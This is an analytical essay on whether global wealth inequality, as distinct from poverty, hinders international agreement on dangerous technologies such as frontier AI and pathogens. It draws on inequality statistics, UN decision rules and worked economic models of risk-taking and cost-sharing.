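# Global wealth inequality as an obstacle to international cooperation on dangerous technologies

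## The claim, the wealth gap and the forums where states negotiate

Global wealth inequality is the uneven distribution of assets among the world's people and among its countries. Dangerous technologies are those whose misuse or failure could cause harm across borders on a very large scale. They include frontier AI (the most capable AI models at a given time), nuclear technology, pathogens and engineered organisms, autonomous weapons, and the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer. No state can keep such harm out by itself, so rules for any of these technologies need many governments to agree. Inequality matters here because those governments differ enormously in what their people own and earn, and in which risks they have the resources to address.

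Many researchers and diplomats think that this gap makes agreement harder, and the charity Oxfam calls extreme economic inequality a key reason why international cooperation fails at all. The argument, as people usually make it, has four links:

1. Poorer states (low- and middle-income countries) have more urgent uses for their money and attention.
2. They distrust safety rules, which they suspect richer states (high-income countries) of using to deny them access to technology.
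3. Regulating dangerous technologies therefore ranks low for their governments.
4. That low ranking blocks international agreement.

Each link in the argument can fail independently. A government might be very short of money and still care about engineered viruses, since an epidemic would hit its people hardest. It might deeply distrust a Western proposal and still sign it. A government that gives the subject low priority may let other states proceed rather than block them.

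Some evidence suggests that African governments give AI safety less priority than development. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches, press releases and statements by ten African governments and the African Union, along with thirteen national AI strategies. They rated the emphasis on development high in all thirteen strategies, but the emphasis on safety high in only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's, and low in six. When governments discussed risk, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy and biased algorithms, and seldom the dangers of increasingly capable frontier systems.

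Iluobe and Selvan see some merit in explaining this pattern by treating AI safety as a luxury good, something a country pursues once it has met its basic needs, but they think the explanation is incomplete. Several of the harms, such as surveillance misuse and lost jobs, have already reached Africa, so a government that delays action is putting off a current problem. They also argue that large technology firms help decide which issues governments prioritize. Income alone does not explain their ratings either, since Rwanda is much poorer per head than Egypt, yet its strategy scored medium-high on safety and Egypt's scored low. The ratings cover only thirteen strategies and rest on two readers' judgments, so they cannot settle the matter.

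The claim that agreement is blocked when states give an issue low priority has been asserted more than tested. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), a report whose two leaders work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, states as background in its preface that differences in development, capacity and priorities among countries have created obstacles to cooperation on AI. It also blames export controls and "technological blockades", which are acts of technologically strong states, for making countries less willing to take part.

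Poorer states can block an agreement only if it depends on them. Most work on catastrophic AI risk has focused on the United States, China and Europe, apparently assuming that other states are marginal. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues instead that countries such as India and Singapore, and certain coalitions, could matter a good deal, partly because "global south" states have long helped design multilateral rules. If other states are marginal, the fourth link is nearly irrelevant for frontier AI, even if the other three hold.

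### Poverty and inequality are different causes

People who make the argument often do not distinguish between two causes, poverty (how little a state has) and inequality (the gap between that state and others).

Competing needs are mainly a result of poverty, while distrust is mainly a result of inequality. If every country's income doubled overnight, each poorer state could pay for more clinics and more regulators, so its interest in safety rules should rise if poverty is the obstacle. But the ratio between rich and poor would stay the same, so little should change if the obstacle is resentment of that ratio. If all states were instead equally poor, there would be no group of rich states to distrust, but no state could staff an inspectorate.

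The remedies also differ. Where poverty is the obstacle, money and capacity-building would help. Capacity-building is the UN's term for help with the skills, institutions and infrastructure a state needs to use or govern a technology. These remedies might do little about distrust unless poorer states also gained a say over the rules and a share of the technology.

Parks and Roberts (2010), in *Climate Change, Social Theory and Justice*, make the fullest case that inequality itself obstructs cooperation. They write about climate talks, but the mechanism they describe is general. Governments spend decades trying to catch up with richer states and mostly fail. Their leaders come to see the world economy as rigged and interpret each new proposal accordingly, even suspecting that the North uses environmental problems as a ruse to hold back their development. The two sides then disagree about what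 a fair deal would be, so negotiators have no obvious point on which to settle. Trust erodes, and some governments will even accept a loss to punish a side they think has cheated them.

At the 2008 UN talks in Poznań, for example, delegates fought over a fund to help poorer states adapt to climate change. A 2% levy on carbon credits raised about $200–300 million a year for the fund, while the UN's climate secretariat estimated that poorer states would eventually need $28–67 billion a year. An Indian negotiator accused richer states of callousness.

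Parks and Roberts show that the mechanism is plausible, but they do not isolate its effect. They follow one long negotiation in a world that was unequal throughout, so they have no equal world to compare it with. Climate negotiations also involve a grievance over richer states having produced most past emissions, which has no exact counterpart in rules about pathogens. Parks and Roberts also record that the United States, Canada and Australia delayed cutting emissions, which neither poverty nor a suspicion of being held back can explain.

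### How wide the gap is

A person's wealth is everything they own, such as houses, land, shares and savings, minus their debts. Their income is what they receive in a year from work, property and pensions. Wealth is more concentrated than income because many people who earn a living own almost nothing.

The *World Inequality Report 2026* (Gómez-Carrera, Chancel and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the richest 10% of the world's people own 75% of personal wealth and receive 53% of income, while the poorest half own 2% and receive 8%. The share of wealth held by the richest 0.001%, about 56,000 adults, rose from about 3.8% in 1995 to roughly 6.1%, three times the share of the poorest half.

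Those shares describe individuals, but states sign treaties, so regional averages are more relevant to a claim about states. The figures below, from Gómez-Carrera and colleagues, are already adjusted for price differences.

| Region | Average monthly income per person, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | €300 |
| South & Southeast Asia | €600 |
| Latin America | €1,100 |
| World | €1,200 |
| Middle East & North Africa | €1,300 |
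| East Asia | €1,500 |
| Russia & Central Asia | €1,700 |
| Europe | €2,900 |
| North America & Oceania | €3,800 |

Average income in North America and Oceania is about thirteen times that in Sub-Saharan Africa, and average wealth per adult is more than sixteen times as high. The World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality*, a chapter of the same report, puts average wealth per adult at 338% of the world average in North America and Oceania and at 20% in Sub-Saharan Africa.

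Income also flows each year from poorer countries to richer ones because richer countries earn more on their foreign assets relative to what they pay on their debts. Investors and central banks everywhere want dollars, euros and other assets they regard as safe, so richer countries can borrow cheaply. They put much of their own money abroad into company shares and direct investment, which yield more. Poorer countries keep savings in safe reserves that yield little and pay high interest rates on their debts. The World Inequality Lab's *Exorbitant Privilege*, another chapter of the report, estimates that the richest fifth of countries (weighted by population) gain about 1% of their GDP a year from this difference in returns, while the other four fifths, including China, have net outflows averaging 2–3% of theirs.

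The report's summary gives a larger figure, around 1% of *global* GDP, and says this is about three times development aid. The chapter's smaller base is probably the right one, because *Has the US exorbitant privilege become a rich world privilege* (2024), a working paper covering 216 economies from 1970 to 2022, also expresses the transfer as 1% of the richest countries' own GDP. The summary's figure is also inconsistent with its comparison to aid, since 1% of world income, at the report's average of about €14,000 a head, is more than €1.1 trillion, or at least five times recent aid.

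Some economists defend the arrangement as a kind of insurance, in which richer countries earn more in normal years and absorb the losses in a crisis. The World Inequality Lab disputes this, citing the 2008 crash, when the richest fifth of countries lost about 3% of GDP and regained it the next year, while middle-ranking countries lost in both years. This evidence comes from only one crisis, though a large one. Fair or not, a steady outflow of this kind helps explain why some finance ministry officials believe the system is rigged.

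By one measure, the gap between rich and poor has narrowed. *The present and future of global inequality* (Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman, 2026), a commentary republished by the Brookings Institution, measures what people spend instead of what they earn or own, because surveys in poorer countries capture spending more reliably than income. By its figures, the poorest half of humanity accounted for 7% of the world's consumption in 2000 and 12% in 2025. The average person in the top 10% consumed about 40 times as much as the average person in the bottom half in 2000, and 18 times as much in 2025.

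Nearly all of that change came from between-country inequality, the part of global inequality due to differences in countries' averages. This part accounted for about 70% of the total in 2000 and has shrunk since, as first China and then India grew faster than the advanced economies. Within-country inequality, the part due to differences among people in the same country, stayed roughly constant, so its share of the total is clearly growing. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues are inconsistent about whether that share has passed half. They put it above half already in the heading of one chart, but in their text they expect it to pass half by the mid-2030s.

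The two groups of economists disagree less than their headlines suggest. The World Inequality Lab also finds that the income of the poorest half has grown faster since 1980 than that of the top 10% as a whole (1.8% a year against 1.2%). The Lab is alarmed about the very top, where income has grown fastest. People there save or invest much of what they gain, so a measure of spending misses this growth.

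The wealth gap between rich and poor countries has narrowed over twenty-five years, but North-South relations at the UN have worsened. The Global Observatory's *Can the G77 Be the Voice of a Rising Global South?* (2024), which draws on interviews with delegates, describes relations around 2015 as fairly amiable and trust today as near a low point. This is a problem for the claim that the gap between countries itself blocks agreement, because a narrower gap should then have made agreement easier.

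The comparison is rough, and defenders of the claim have some replies to it. Wars and a pandemic came in between. Many countries also did not converge, and Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues themselves name Afghanistan, Yemen, Haiti and some of the poorest countries in Africa. National Herald's *Gap between rich and poor nations growing even wider* covers a UN report that attributes worsening inequality between nations to new trade barriers and repeated climate shocks. Nobody has shown whether governments resent the relative gap or the absolute one, and the two can move in opposite directions. Average consumption in India rose from a sixteenth of the American level in 2000 to an eighth now, but American consumption also grew so much that the absolute gap is wider than ever.

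Inequality within countries makes up a growing share of global inequality, which raises another difficulty. A billionaire in Mumbai and a farm laborer in Bihar are represented by the same seat at the UN, and their government may not want what the laborer wants. The term "poorer states" now covers countries with space programs and large AI firms as well as countries where most people lack electricity. The latter face much more pressure from competing needs.

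### Debt, aid and the other calls on a budget

Interest payments put pressure on the poorest governments. Developing countries paid $995 billion in net interest on their public debt in 2025, according to *A world of debt* (2026), a report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. In 51 of these countries, home to 3.7 billion people, the government spends more on interest than on either education or health. That is 1.2 billion more people than in 2010. The share of Africans living in such a country rose especially fast, from 24% in 2010 to 65% in 2023.

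This bill reflects both poverty and inequality. UNCTAD calculates that developing countries would save around $500 billion a year if they could borrow at the rates developed countries pay. About half of the bill therefore comes from the difference in borrowing terms between the two groups, and finance ministers can cite that figure when they complain of unequal treatment.

The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts aid from its donor members at $174.3 billion, down 23.1% in real terms, the largest yearly drop on record. The United States accounted for three quarters of the fall. Developing countries paid nearly six times as much in interest in 2025 as donors gave in aid.

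The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026), a brief from June, projects that official development assistance (ODA), the formal name for government aid, will fall by a further 6.9% in 2026, to its lowest level since 2014. It also projects an 11.6% drop in direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa. Health aid has the largest projected fall of any sector, at 29–46% between 2024 and 2026. Over those two years, the OECD projected that health aid would fall by 46.6% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 53.5% in Uganda, both of which were fighting Ebola when the brief appeared.

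Surveillance of outbreaks in central Africa protects everybody, but in this case richer states are moving their money elsewhere. This complicates the usual story, in which poorer states neglect a shared danger while richer ones attend to it. The cuts also affect the negotiating system, where core funding for UN organizations is expected to be about 31% lower in 2026 than in 2024.

It is less clear that debt and aid cuts explain a government's silence on frontier AI or autonomous weapons. Joining a negotiation costs a government a few salaries and some air fares, far less than the interest on its debt. The main shortage is probably of staff. Most poorer states' missions to the UN have only a handful of diplomats, as the Global Observatory found, and a diplomat who must cover sanctions, climate finance and Palestine in the same week has little time left for a draft on machine learning. If so,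 fairly modest help with staffing would help these governments take part even if their debts remained unpaid.

### Who can stop an agreement

Whether a low priority turns into a blocked agreement depends on how the forum decides, and UN forums decide in very different ways.

In the General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote, whatever its size or wealth. Ordinary resolutions need a simple majority of those voting, and important questions such as peace and security need two thirds. Abstentions do not count as votes, so a government that does not care about a text can abstain or stay away without blocking it. The Assembly's resolutions can launch a negotiation or set up an expert panel, but they are recommendations and cannot oblige a state to inspect a laboratory.

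The Security Council can bind every member of the UN. A substantive decision needs votes in favor from nine of its fifteen members and no vote against from any of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of the five is a low-income country. The ten elected members include many poorer states. Seven elected members together could block a resolution by withholding their votes, but none has a veto.

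Many bodies that deal with weapons work by consensus, meaning that a text passes only if no participating state objects. They include the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and the meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Any state, rich or poor, can block a text, but it has to object openly because silence counts as consent. Indifference alone doesn't block a text, so the claim can explain a deadlock there only through distrust or some other active motive. Indifference can still weaken a treaty later, because a treaty binds only the states that ratify it and works only where someone carries it out.

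Most poorer states negotiate jointly at the UN through the Group of 77 (G77) and China, the main bloc of developing countries. It began in 1964 with 77 members and now has 134, which are home to more than 80% of the world's people, according to a count reported by Bernama (2026). If all 134 vote the same way, they have slightly more than two-thirds of the votes in the General Assembly. In 2023, poorer states used their numbers to start work on a binding UN framework for tax cooperation. The vote was 125 to 48, with opposition from richer states that wanted to leave the subject to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. On AI, the bloc has mainly pushed for access and capacity-building.

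Every decision inside the G77 needs consensus, but the Global Observatory reports that only some 10 to 30 members take an active part and that small missions often cannot send anyone to the meetings. A few uncompromising members, including Cuba and Pakistan, have unusual influence, and China, once a silent observer, now acts something like a big brother. The group's negotiators often arrive with a fixed position and no authority to make concessions. *Powerful but dysfunctional?*, an academic article on the group's decision-making, likewise concludes that the dominance of a few members can reinforce North-South tensions. A hard line from the G77 may therefore reflect the views of only a dozen delegations, with a hundred others absent, and so be a poor guide to what poorer states in general want.

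The bloc includes high-income states as well as some of the poorest on earth, so a theory that explains alliances by material interest would predict a split. *Southern Solidarity* (Draguljić and Anspach, 2025) found that the bloc's solidarity in the General Assembly remains intact even as its members' incomes diverge. That finding fits badly with poverty as the cause of the North-South divide (the lasting difference in wealth, power and negotiating position between richer and poorer states), since members that have escaped poverty mostly stay. It fits better with a shared memory of unequal treatment, of the kind Parks and Roberts describe, though another, simpler explanation is that small states get more from bargaining in a group of 134 than they would alone.

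## What economic models predict when rich and poor face a shared danger

In real negotiations, poverty and inequality nearly always occur together, so it is hard to tell which one a government is reacting to. Economists can separate the two in a model by changing one and holding the other fixed. Only a society's own poverty matters in models of how much danger it will accept in exchange for growth. When models instead examine how several parties split the cost of protection, inequality between the parties can matter by itself, though not always in the direction people expect.

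### Accepting danger for the sake of growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagined a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by a growth rate g but carries a probability δ that the AI kills everybody. The society should keep running the AI as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk.

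To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life, v, in years of consumption. A typical value for a year of an American's life is around $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about six. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as v is below g/δ.

Suppose the AI adds 10% a year to consumption and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is then 10, and the society should run the AI until growth has raised v from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly an extra dollar adds less to people's well-being as they get richer. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, v rises so slowly that the society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a more sharply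 curved function, it stops after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

Jones admits that he made up the yearly risks, and the answer is very sensitive to them. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below the American value of 6, so Americans should not run the AI at all.

Jones adds that people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, would be more willing to take such gambles. His formulas imply that, at the 2% risk, a society should carry on if it consumes less than 37% of the American average under logarithmic utility, or less than 86% under the sharper curve. Americans would want to ban the same machine immediately. Rich and poor societies could therefore disagree about a ban even if they agreed completely about the danger.

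The size of the effect is easier to see in a one-off gamble in which consumption doubles or, with probability d, everyone dies and utility falls to zero. With American consumption set at 1, the utility function 7 − 1/c matches Jones's American value of life with the sharper curve, and 6 + ln c matches it with the logarithmic one. A society accepts the gamble if (1 − d) × u(2c) is at least u(c), so the highest risk it will take is 1 − u(c)/u(2c). Under the sharper curve, doubling consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.5 for a society at c = 1, which would accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/6.5, or 7.7%. For a society at a fifth of that level (c = 0.2), utility would rise from 2 to 4.5, and it would accept a risk of up to 56%.

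| Society's consumption (US = 1) | Highest risk accepted, u = 7 − 1/c | Highest risk accepted, u = 6 + ln c |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, 1 | 7.7% | 10.4% |
| Poor, 0.2 | 56% | 13.6% |
| Rich after all incomes double, 2 | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| Poor after all incomes double, 0.4 | 22% | 12.0% |

If all incomes double, the poor society's limit falls from 56% to 22% under the sharper curve, even though the rich society still has five times as much. Making only the rich society richer would not change the poor society's limit, because each society's limit depends only on its own consumption. In this model, the difference between the limits therefore comes entirely from poverty, and growth in poorer countries would shrink it even if the income gap never closed.

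The 56% figure is hard to take seriously, though, because it applies an American valuation to incomes too low for it to fit. At a fifth of American consumption, the sharper function makes a year of life worth only 0.4 years of consumption, and Jones notes reasons to doubt any value below one. Below a seventh of American consumption, utility turns negative, meaning that people would be better off dead. Average income in Sub-Saharan Africa is about a thirteenth of the level in North America and Oceania, so the function absurdly implies that the average person there would be better off dead. The logarithmic function gives a society at a thirteenth a limit of about 17%, against 10.4% for the rich society. A difference of that size could cause friction but is unlikely to explain a deadlock.

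Curvature also determines whether poorer states should spend less on safety. A follow-up paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), estimates that at this kind of valuation, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of its scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Under the logarithmic function, people who consume a fifth as much as Americans would give up nearly three quarters as large a share of their consumption for the same reduction in risk, but under the more sharply curved function the share would be only a fifteenth as large as Americans'.

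So far we have assumed that AI raises consumption by the same proportion in both societies, which overstates the poor society's gain if most of the profits go to the countries that own the models. Suppose instead that the rich society's consumption doubles while the poor society's rises by only 10%. Under logarithmic utility, the poor society now accepts a risk of just 2.1%, a fifth of what the rich one accepts, and becomes the more cautious of the two. Under the sharper curve, its limit is 18.5%, still higher than the rich society's. A government that expects little from frontier AI thus has a good reason to want it restrained, however poor its people are.

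Better medicine could have the opposite effect. Jones also considered an AI that carries a one-time risk of extinction when a society adopts it. With the sharper curve, the society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for faster growth alone, but up to 29% if the AI also halves the ordinary death rate, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra dollars do. Poorer countries have more early deaths to prevent, so their governments may value the promise of cures more than the promise of consumption. But existing medicines could prevent many of those deaths without any risk of extinction.

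### Safety as a luxury

In Jones's model, society can only run the AI or stop it. In practice, a society can also pay to make a technology safer, and *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models this option. In this model, technology grows steadily, and each advance makes the world richer and more dangerous. A planner decides each year how much potential consumption to give up to reduce the danger, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection.

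When people are poor, an extra dollar matters a great deal and the planner places little value on the future they would lose, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the yearly risk of catastrophe rises. Once people are richer, an extra dollar matters less and the future is worth more, so the planner gives up more and more consumption for safety and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner summarize this mechanism as "Safety is a luxury." Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and they have described pollution the same way.

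In their simulation, which starts in 1949, the yearly risk is about 0.1% today and peaks around the middle of this century. Humanity's chance of long-run survival from today is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would spend less time in the dangerous middle period. The result again requires utility to have enough curvature. If utility is logarithmic or less curved, the risk never falls fast enough and catastrophe is eventually certain. In the newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

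The model doesn't directly support the conclusion that poorer states are at an early point on the curve and will come to care about safety when they are richer. It has one planner for the whole world, whose technology sets both how rich people are and how much danger they face. A poorer state has little consumption to spare, as in the model's early years, but faces danger from technology at the world's frontier, as in the later years. When choosing their value of life, Trammell and Aschenbrenner considered only countries advanced enough to deploy such technology.

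*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that models of this kind appear to fit data on how societies shift their priorities from growth to safety. But a trend over time is weak evidence about differences between countries today, and Iluobe and Selvan's safety ratings of African AI strategies don't rise consistently with income.

The model also leaves out rivalry. In a 2019 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of being conquered can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. The objection is serious for AI and nuclear weapons, because the leading states are rich and are building them quickly anyway. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their results assume sensible policy, and that a severe and lasting enough policy failure could reverse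 them.

### Small members and large ones

Protection against a shared danger is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. This allows free riding, which is enjoying the good while leaving others to pay for it. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) worked out who is likely to free ride.

In one economic model, two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, have the same income per head and the same tastes, but Big Atlantis has twice as many people. Each country buys defense until one more unit would cost more than it is worth to that country. A unit protects both countries but is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis because it protects twice as many people there. If Big Atlantis paid twice as much as its ally, either it would want more defense or Little Atlantis would want less. Little Atlantis therefore cuts its spending and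 relies on its ally's army, and in the simplest version of the model it pays nothing. Together they also buy too little defense, because neither counts the benefit to the other.

Data on fourteen NATO members in 1964 fitted the prediction. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defense and Luxembourg 1.7%, and larger economies tended to spend a larger share (rank correlation 0.49). A similar pattern appeared at the UN in 1961, where larger economies came closer to paying their full assessments. Zeckhauser later saw the same pattern in OPEC, where Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, had to cut output disproportionately to keep oil prices up.

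These results depend on the size of a country's economy, not on how poor its people are. The relationship in NATO still held when Olson and Zeckhauser kept income per head constant. Turkey, with an income of $216 per head, spent 5.8% of its national product on defense, while Denmark, with $1,636, spent 3.3%. If the theory is right, Luxembourg is as likely to free ride as Laos, and both are more likely to than India. Since most poor countries also have small economies, it is easy to mistake an effect of size for an effect of poverty.

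A free rider also differs from a state that blocks agreement. Little Atlantis does not stop its ally from buying an army, and the larger the big ally's stake, the more it will pay alone. Olson and Zeckhauser thought small members have the stronger bargaining position, because a large one cannot credibly threaten to leave itself undefended. Richer states may therefore be right that poorer ones contribute too little, but the shortfall may not affect whether protection exists.

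Their remedy was to change how allies split the cost of each additional unit. NATO members had agreed fixed percentages for shared supply depots and pipelines, so a small country that wanted another pipeline paid only part of the price. For these projects the pattern reversed, and smaller economies tended to pay a larger share of their income. This was partly self-interest, because the facilities were in Europe and became the property of the host country.

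### Why equal sacrifice can be a bad deal for the poorer party

A fixed percentage works only if everyone accepts it. The obvious fair rule, that each party gives up the same proportion of what it has, can leave the poorer party worse off than having no agreement. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) shows this in a two-party model.

Each party divides its endowment, the resources it can use, between shared protection and its own consumption. Its utility is ln B + ln c, where B is the two parties' total spending on protection and c is the party's own consumption. This equals ln(B × c), so a party is better off whenever B × c is larger.

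Suppose the poor party has an endowment of 8 and the rich party has 12. Without an agreement, each pays for protection until another unit is worth no more to it than a unit of consumption, which happens when its consumption c equals total protection B. The poor party pays 1.33, the rich party pays 5.33, and each keeps 6.67. The poor party partly free-rides, paying 17% of its endowment while the rich party pays 44%.

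Now suppose that the two parties cooperate in the way the economist John Roemer proposed, which he named after Kant's rule that people should act as they would want everyone to act. Each party chooses its contribution as if the other party had to change its contribution in the same proportion. In this model, both contribute half of what they have, and total protection rises from 6.67 to 10.

| Arrangement | Poor party pays / keeps | Rich party pays / keeps | Poor party's utility | Rich party's utility |
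|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1.33 / 6.67 | 5.33 / 6.67 | 3.794 | 3.794 |
| Each gives half | 4 / 4 | 6 / 6 | 3.689 | 4.094 |
| Rich party transfers 1, then each gives half | 4.5 / 4.5 | 5.5 / 5.5 | 3.807 | 4.007 |
| Each keeps the same amount | 3 / 5 | 7 / 5 | 3.912 | 3.912 |

If each gives half, the poor party gets 1.5 times as much protection but only 0.6 times as much consumption. Since 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.9, it is worse off and refuses. The rich party gets the same extra protection but loses only a tenth of its consumption, so it would gladly sign.

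If the poor party's endowment is e₁ and the rich party's is e₂, the poor party has B × c = (e₁ + e₂)/2 × e₁/2 under the agreement and ((e₁ + e₂)/3)² without it. The agreement is better for the poor party only if 9e₁ is greater than 4(e₁ + e₂), which means that e₂ must be less than 5/4 of e₁. In the example the ratio is 12 to 8, or 1.5, so the gap is too wide for the poor party to gain from the agreement.

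A side payment, meaning money or technology that leaves a party better off for joining, removes the obstacle. If the rich party first gives the poor party 1, the endowments become 9 and 11 and their ratio falls to 1.22. Without an agreement, each party's utility is still 3.794, because the total endowment has not changed and the poor party contributes more toward protection. With the agreement, utility is 3.807 for the poor party and 4.007 for the rich party, so both gain. Both would also gain with any other transfer between about 0.9 and 3.1. The fund for poorer states under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, makes payments of this kind.

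Here the gap itself causes the refusal. The poorer party refuses whether the two have 8 and 12 or 80 and 120, but two parties with 8 each would both accept. This result supports the claim that inequality, as distinct from poverty, obstructs agreement more clearly than any other result from these models.

With a wider gap, the side payment has to be conditional on joining the agreement. Suppose the endowments are 4 and 16. Without an agreement, the poor party pays nothing and the rich party buys 8 units of protection alone. The rich party would have to hand over at least 4.9 in advance to bring the ratio below 5/4, which would leave it worse off than with no agreement. A smaller advance gift would also fail, because the poor party would do better to keep the money and refuse to give half. But a payment of 3 that the poor party receives only if it joins leaves both slightly better off (B ×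 c rises from 32 to 35 for the poor party and from 64 to 65 for the rich one).

The same example also counts against the claim. Without an agreement, parties with 4 and 16 end up with 8 units of protection, while parties with 10 each end up with only 6.67, because concentrating resources in one party gives it a reason to act alone. At a ratio of thirteen to one, roughly the income gap between North America and Sub-Saharan Africa, the rich party would buy 6.5 units alone, and full cooperation would raise the total to only 7. Although extreme inequality makes equal sacrifice unacceptable to the poor party, that party's money would add little protection.

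Sloev and Lianos describe two further difficulties over what counts as fair. The first is that the parties could reasonably choose a rule other than equal proportions, such as each keeping the same amount. With 8 and 12, each would keep 5. Both would be better off than without an agreement, and no separate transfer is needed, but the rich party prefers equal proportions and the poor party prefers equal remainders. The poor party in the example is therefore refusing the proportional rule rather than cooperation itself. The second difficulty is that even if both accept that they should share out what is left, they have to choose among many efficient divisions. If they expect not to agree on one, they may settle for the cruder proportional rule or not start at all. Parks and Roberts describe the same difficulty in climate talks.

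The figure of 5/4 comes from a model with two parties and one specific utility function, so it can't be assumed to hold for 193 states. The model also assumes that each party can commit to paying, whereas real governments, like the players in laboratory experiments, can often back out.

### Whose cooperation each technology needs

In both cost-sharing models, protection is the sum of what everyone contributes. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) that many public goods work differently. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level of protection for everyone, as when each family guards one stretch of a sea wall. Protection from a best-shot good depends only on the largest single contribution.

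Free riding is worst for best-shot goods, because everyone can wait for somebody else to provide them. It is much milder for weakest-link goods, because a party that holds back also lowers its own protection. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this ordering in the laboratory.

The economist Scott Barrett applied the same division to international problems in his book *Why Cooperate?*. According to a review by Anomaly (2009), also titled *Why Cooperate?*, his best-shot cases include deflecting an asteroid, which one capable country could do for everyone. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good because the virus can return from any country where it survives. Protecting the ozone layer depends on the sum of many countries' efforts. The table extends the division to other dangerous technologies, and some of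 its entries are debatable.

| Protection | Kind of public good | Whose cooperation matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping ozone-depleting chemicals out of the air | Summed | Large producers and users, rich or poor |
| Containing a dangerous pathogen | Weakest-link | Every state where it could escape or spread |
| Inventing a vaccine | Best-shot | Any one state or firm that can do it |
| Guarding nuclear material | Weakest-link | States that hold the material |
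| Limiting autonomous weapons | Between summed and weakest-link | States that make, sell or buy them |
| Restraint in building frontier AI | Weakest-link | The few states whose firms can build it |
| Finding a method that makes AI safe | Best-shot | Any one laboratory, if it shares the method |

Poorer states matter most when the danger is a pathogen. If a clinic in a poor district misses an outbreak, the disease can spread to every other country, and no amount of spending elsewhere fully makes up for that. Poverty obstructs safety here by limiting what a government can afford rather than by changing how it votes.

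For weakest-link goods, a wide wealth gap also gives the richer party a selfish reason to fund the poorer party's defenses. With the same endowments of 4 and 16, but protection equal to the smaller of the two contributions, the poor party spends 2 and keeps 2. The rich party gains nothing by spending more than 2 on its own defenses, so it spends 2 and keeps 14, and its B × c is 28. If it instead adds 2.5 to the poor party's defenses and spends 4.5 on its own, protection rises to 4.5 and it keeps 9, so its B × c rises to 40.5. Both parties are much better off, provided that the poor party doesn't cut its own spending in response. This implies that richer states should be eager to fund disease surveillance in central Africa, yet they are cutting health aid there. Either their governments don't see surveillance as a weakest-link good, or they are not acting in their own long-term interest.

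Nuclear material and autonomous weapons involve fewer states. A country with no uranium or plutonium has nothing to guard, though smugglers might still cross its territory. Each arsenal of autonomous weapons adds to the danger, and if one major producer refuses to cooperate, its rivals have a reason to refuse too. A poorer state that buys these weapons also matters, but the producers could limit sales to it without its consent.

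Of these technologies, frontier AI has the fewest developers. If the danger comes from training a system that nobody can control, the weakest link is the most reckless of a handful of developers, and nearly all poorer states could stay out of an agreement without weakening it. China is the main exception if it counts as a poorer state, as its place in the G77 and China group suggests, but its position in AI has little to do with poverty.

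Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes its internal parameters), and the best of these are only months behind the best closed models. A rule against misusing a capability therefore needs enforcement in many more countries soon after the capability appears. A government with no AI laboratory, and no staff to investigate crimes committed with AI, could become a weak link within a year. But a few firms, mostly in China and the United States, decide whether to publish the parameters, so an agreement on what they may release would still involve very few governments.

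### Distrust, domestic politics and unequal exposure

None of these models includes poorer states' distrust of safety rules, but the side-payment example gives a rough idea of how much more a rich state would have to offer because of it. Suppose the rich party with 12 promises the transfer of 1, but the poor party must commit to giving half before it knows whether the money will arrive. The poor party gets a utility of 3.807 if the promise is kept and 3.689 if it is broken, against 3.794 for staying out, so it should join only if it thinks the promise is at least 89% likely to be kept. If the promised transfer were 3, a probability of about one in three would be enough, and the rich party would still gain slightly from the agreement. In this example, agreement is still possible despite distrust, but a rich state with a record of broken promises has to offer more. The calculation doesn't cover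 the governments that, according to Parks and Roberts, would accept a loss out of spite.

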